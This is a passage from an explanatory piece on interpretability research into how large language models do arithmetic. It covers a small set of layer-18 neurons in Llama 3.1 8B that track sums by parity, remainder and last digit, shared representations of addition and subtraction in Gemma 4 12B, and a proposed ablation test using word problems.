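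Much of the computation at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. These neurons form groups, and each group's response repeats at a different interval as the sum increases. One group tracks whether the sum is odd or even, another its remainder after division by 5, and another its last digit. A sum of 14, for example, is even, has a remainder of 4 and ends in 4. Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing the rest of the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. Nearly all the neurons that matter most for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

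This is strong evidence of a shared mechanism for adding small numbers, but not yet of a faculty for arithmetic, because Feucht and colleagues did not test subtraction, multiplication or distances between dates. They also studied only one model. Damaging an arithmetic faculty should leave other abilities intact, so someone would have to remove the 28 neurons and test grammar and social reasoning.

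In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used the same search method to compare addition with subtraction, and text with images of text, in Gemma 4 12B. The directions that control the answer in one operation had, on average, 77.3 per cent of their normal effect when used for the other. When the operation stayed the same but the input switched between text and images, the average was 53.2 per cent, rising to 91.4 per cent after the researchers rotated and rescaled one set of values to fit the other.

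The rotation shows that numbers are arranged in much the same way in the two formats, but not that one mechanism reads both, because the researchers supplied the rotation and the model may contain nothing equivalent. Juan and colleagues also took their measurements at layer 43 of 48, when the answer was nearly ready, so addition and subtraction may still be calculated by different parts of the model, with the results represented in a common form.

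The best clue so far about word problems is that Cheng and colleagues found that calculation starts at layer 18 in Llama 3 8B, the same layer where Feucht and colleagues found the adding neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Word problems may not use those same neurons, however. Mamidanna and colleagues found that their stripped-down model completed "The sum of A and B is" perfectly but almost never solved a story about John's and Jane's cookies, which the full model solved 99.8 per cent of the time. The stripped-down model evidently lacks something that stories need, which could be an earlier stage that relates the numbers to the people in the story, a different route by which the numbers reach the last position, or a different way of calculating.

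A researcher could help decide between these possibilities by removing the 28 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, giving it the story about 5 apples and 3 more, and asking separately for the expression and the answer. If calculation is a separate stage that uses the same adding mechanism as plain sums, the model should still write 5 + 3 but often fail to give 8.
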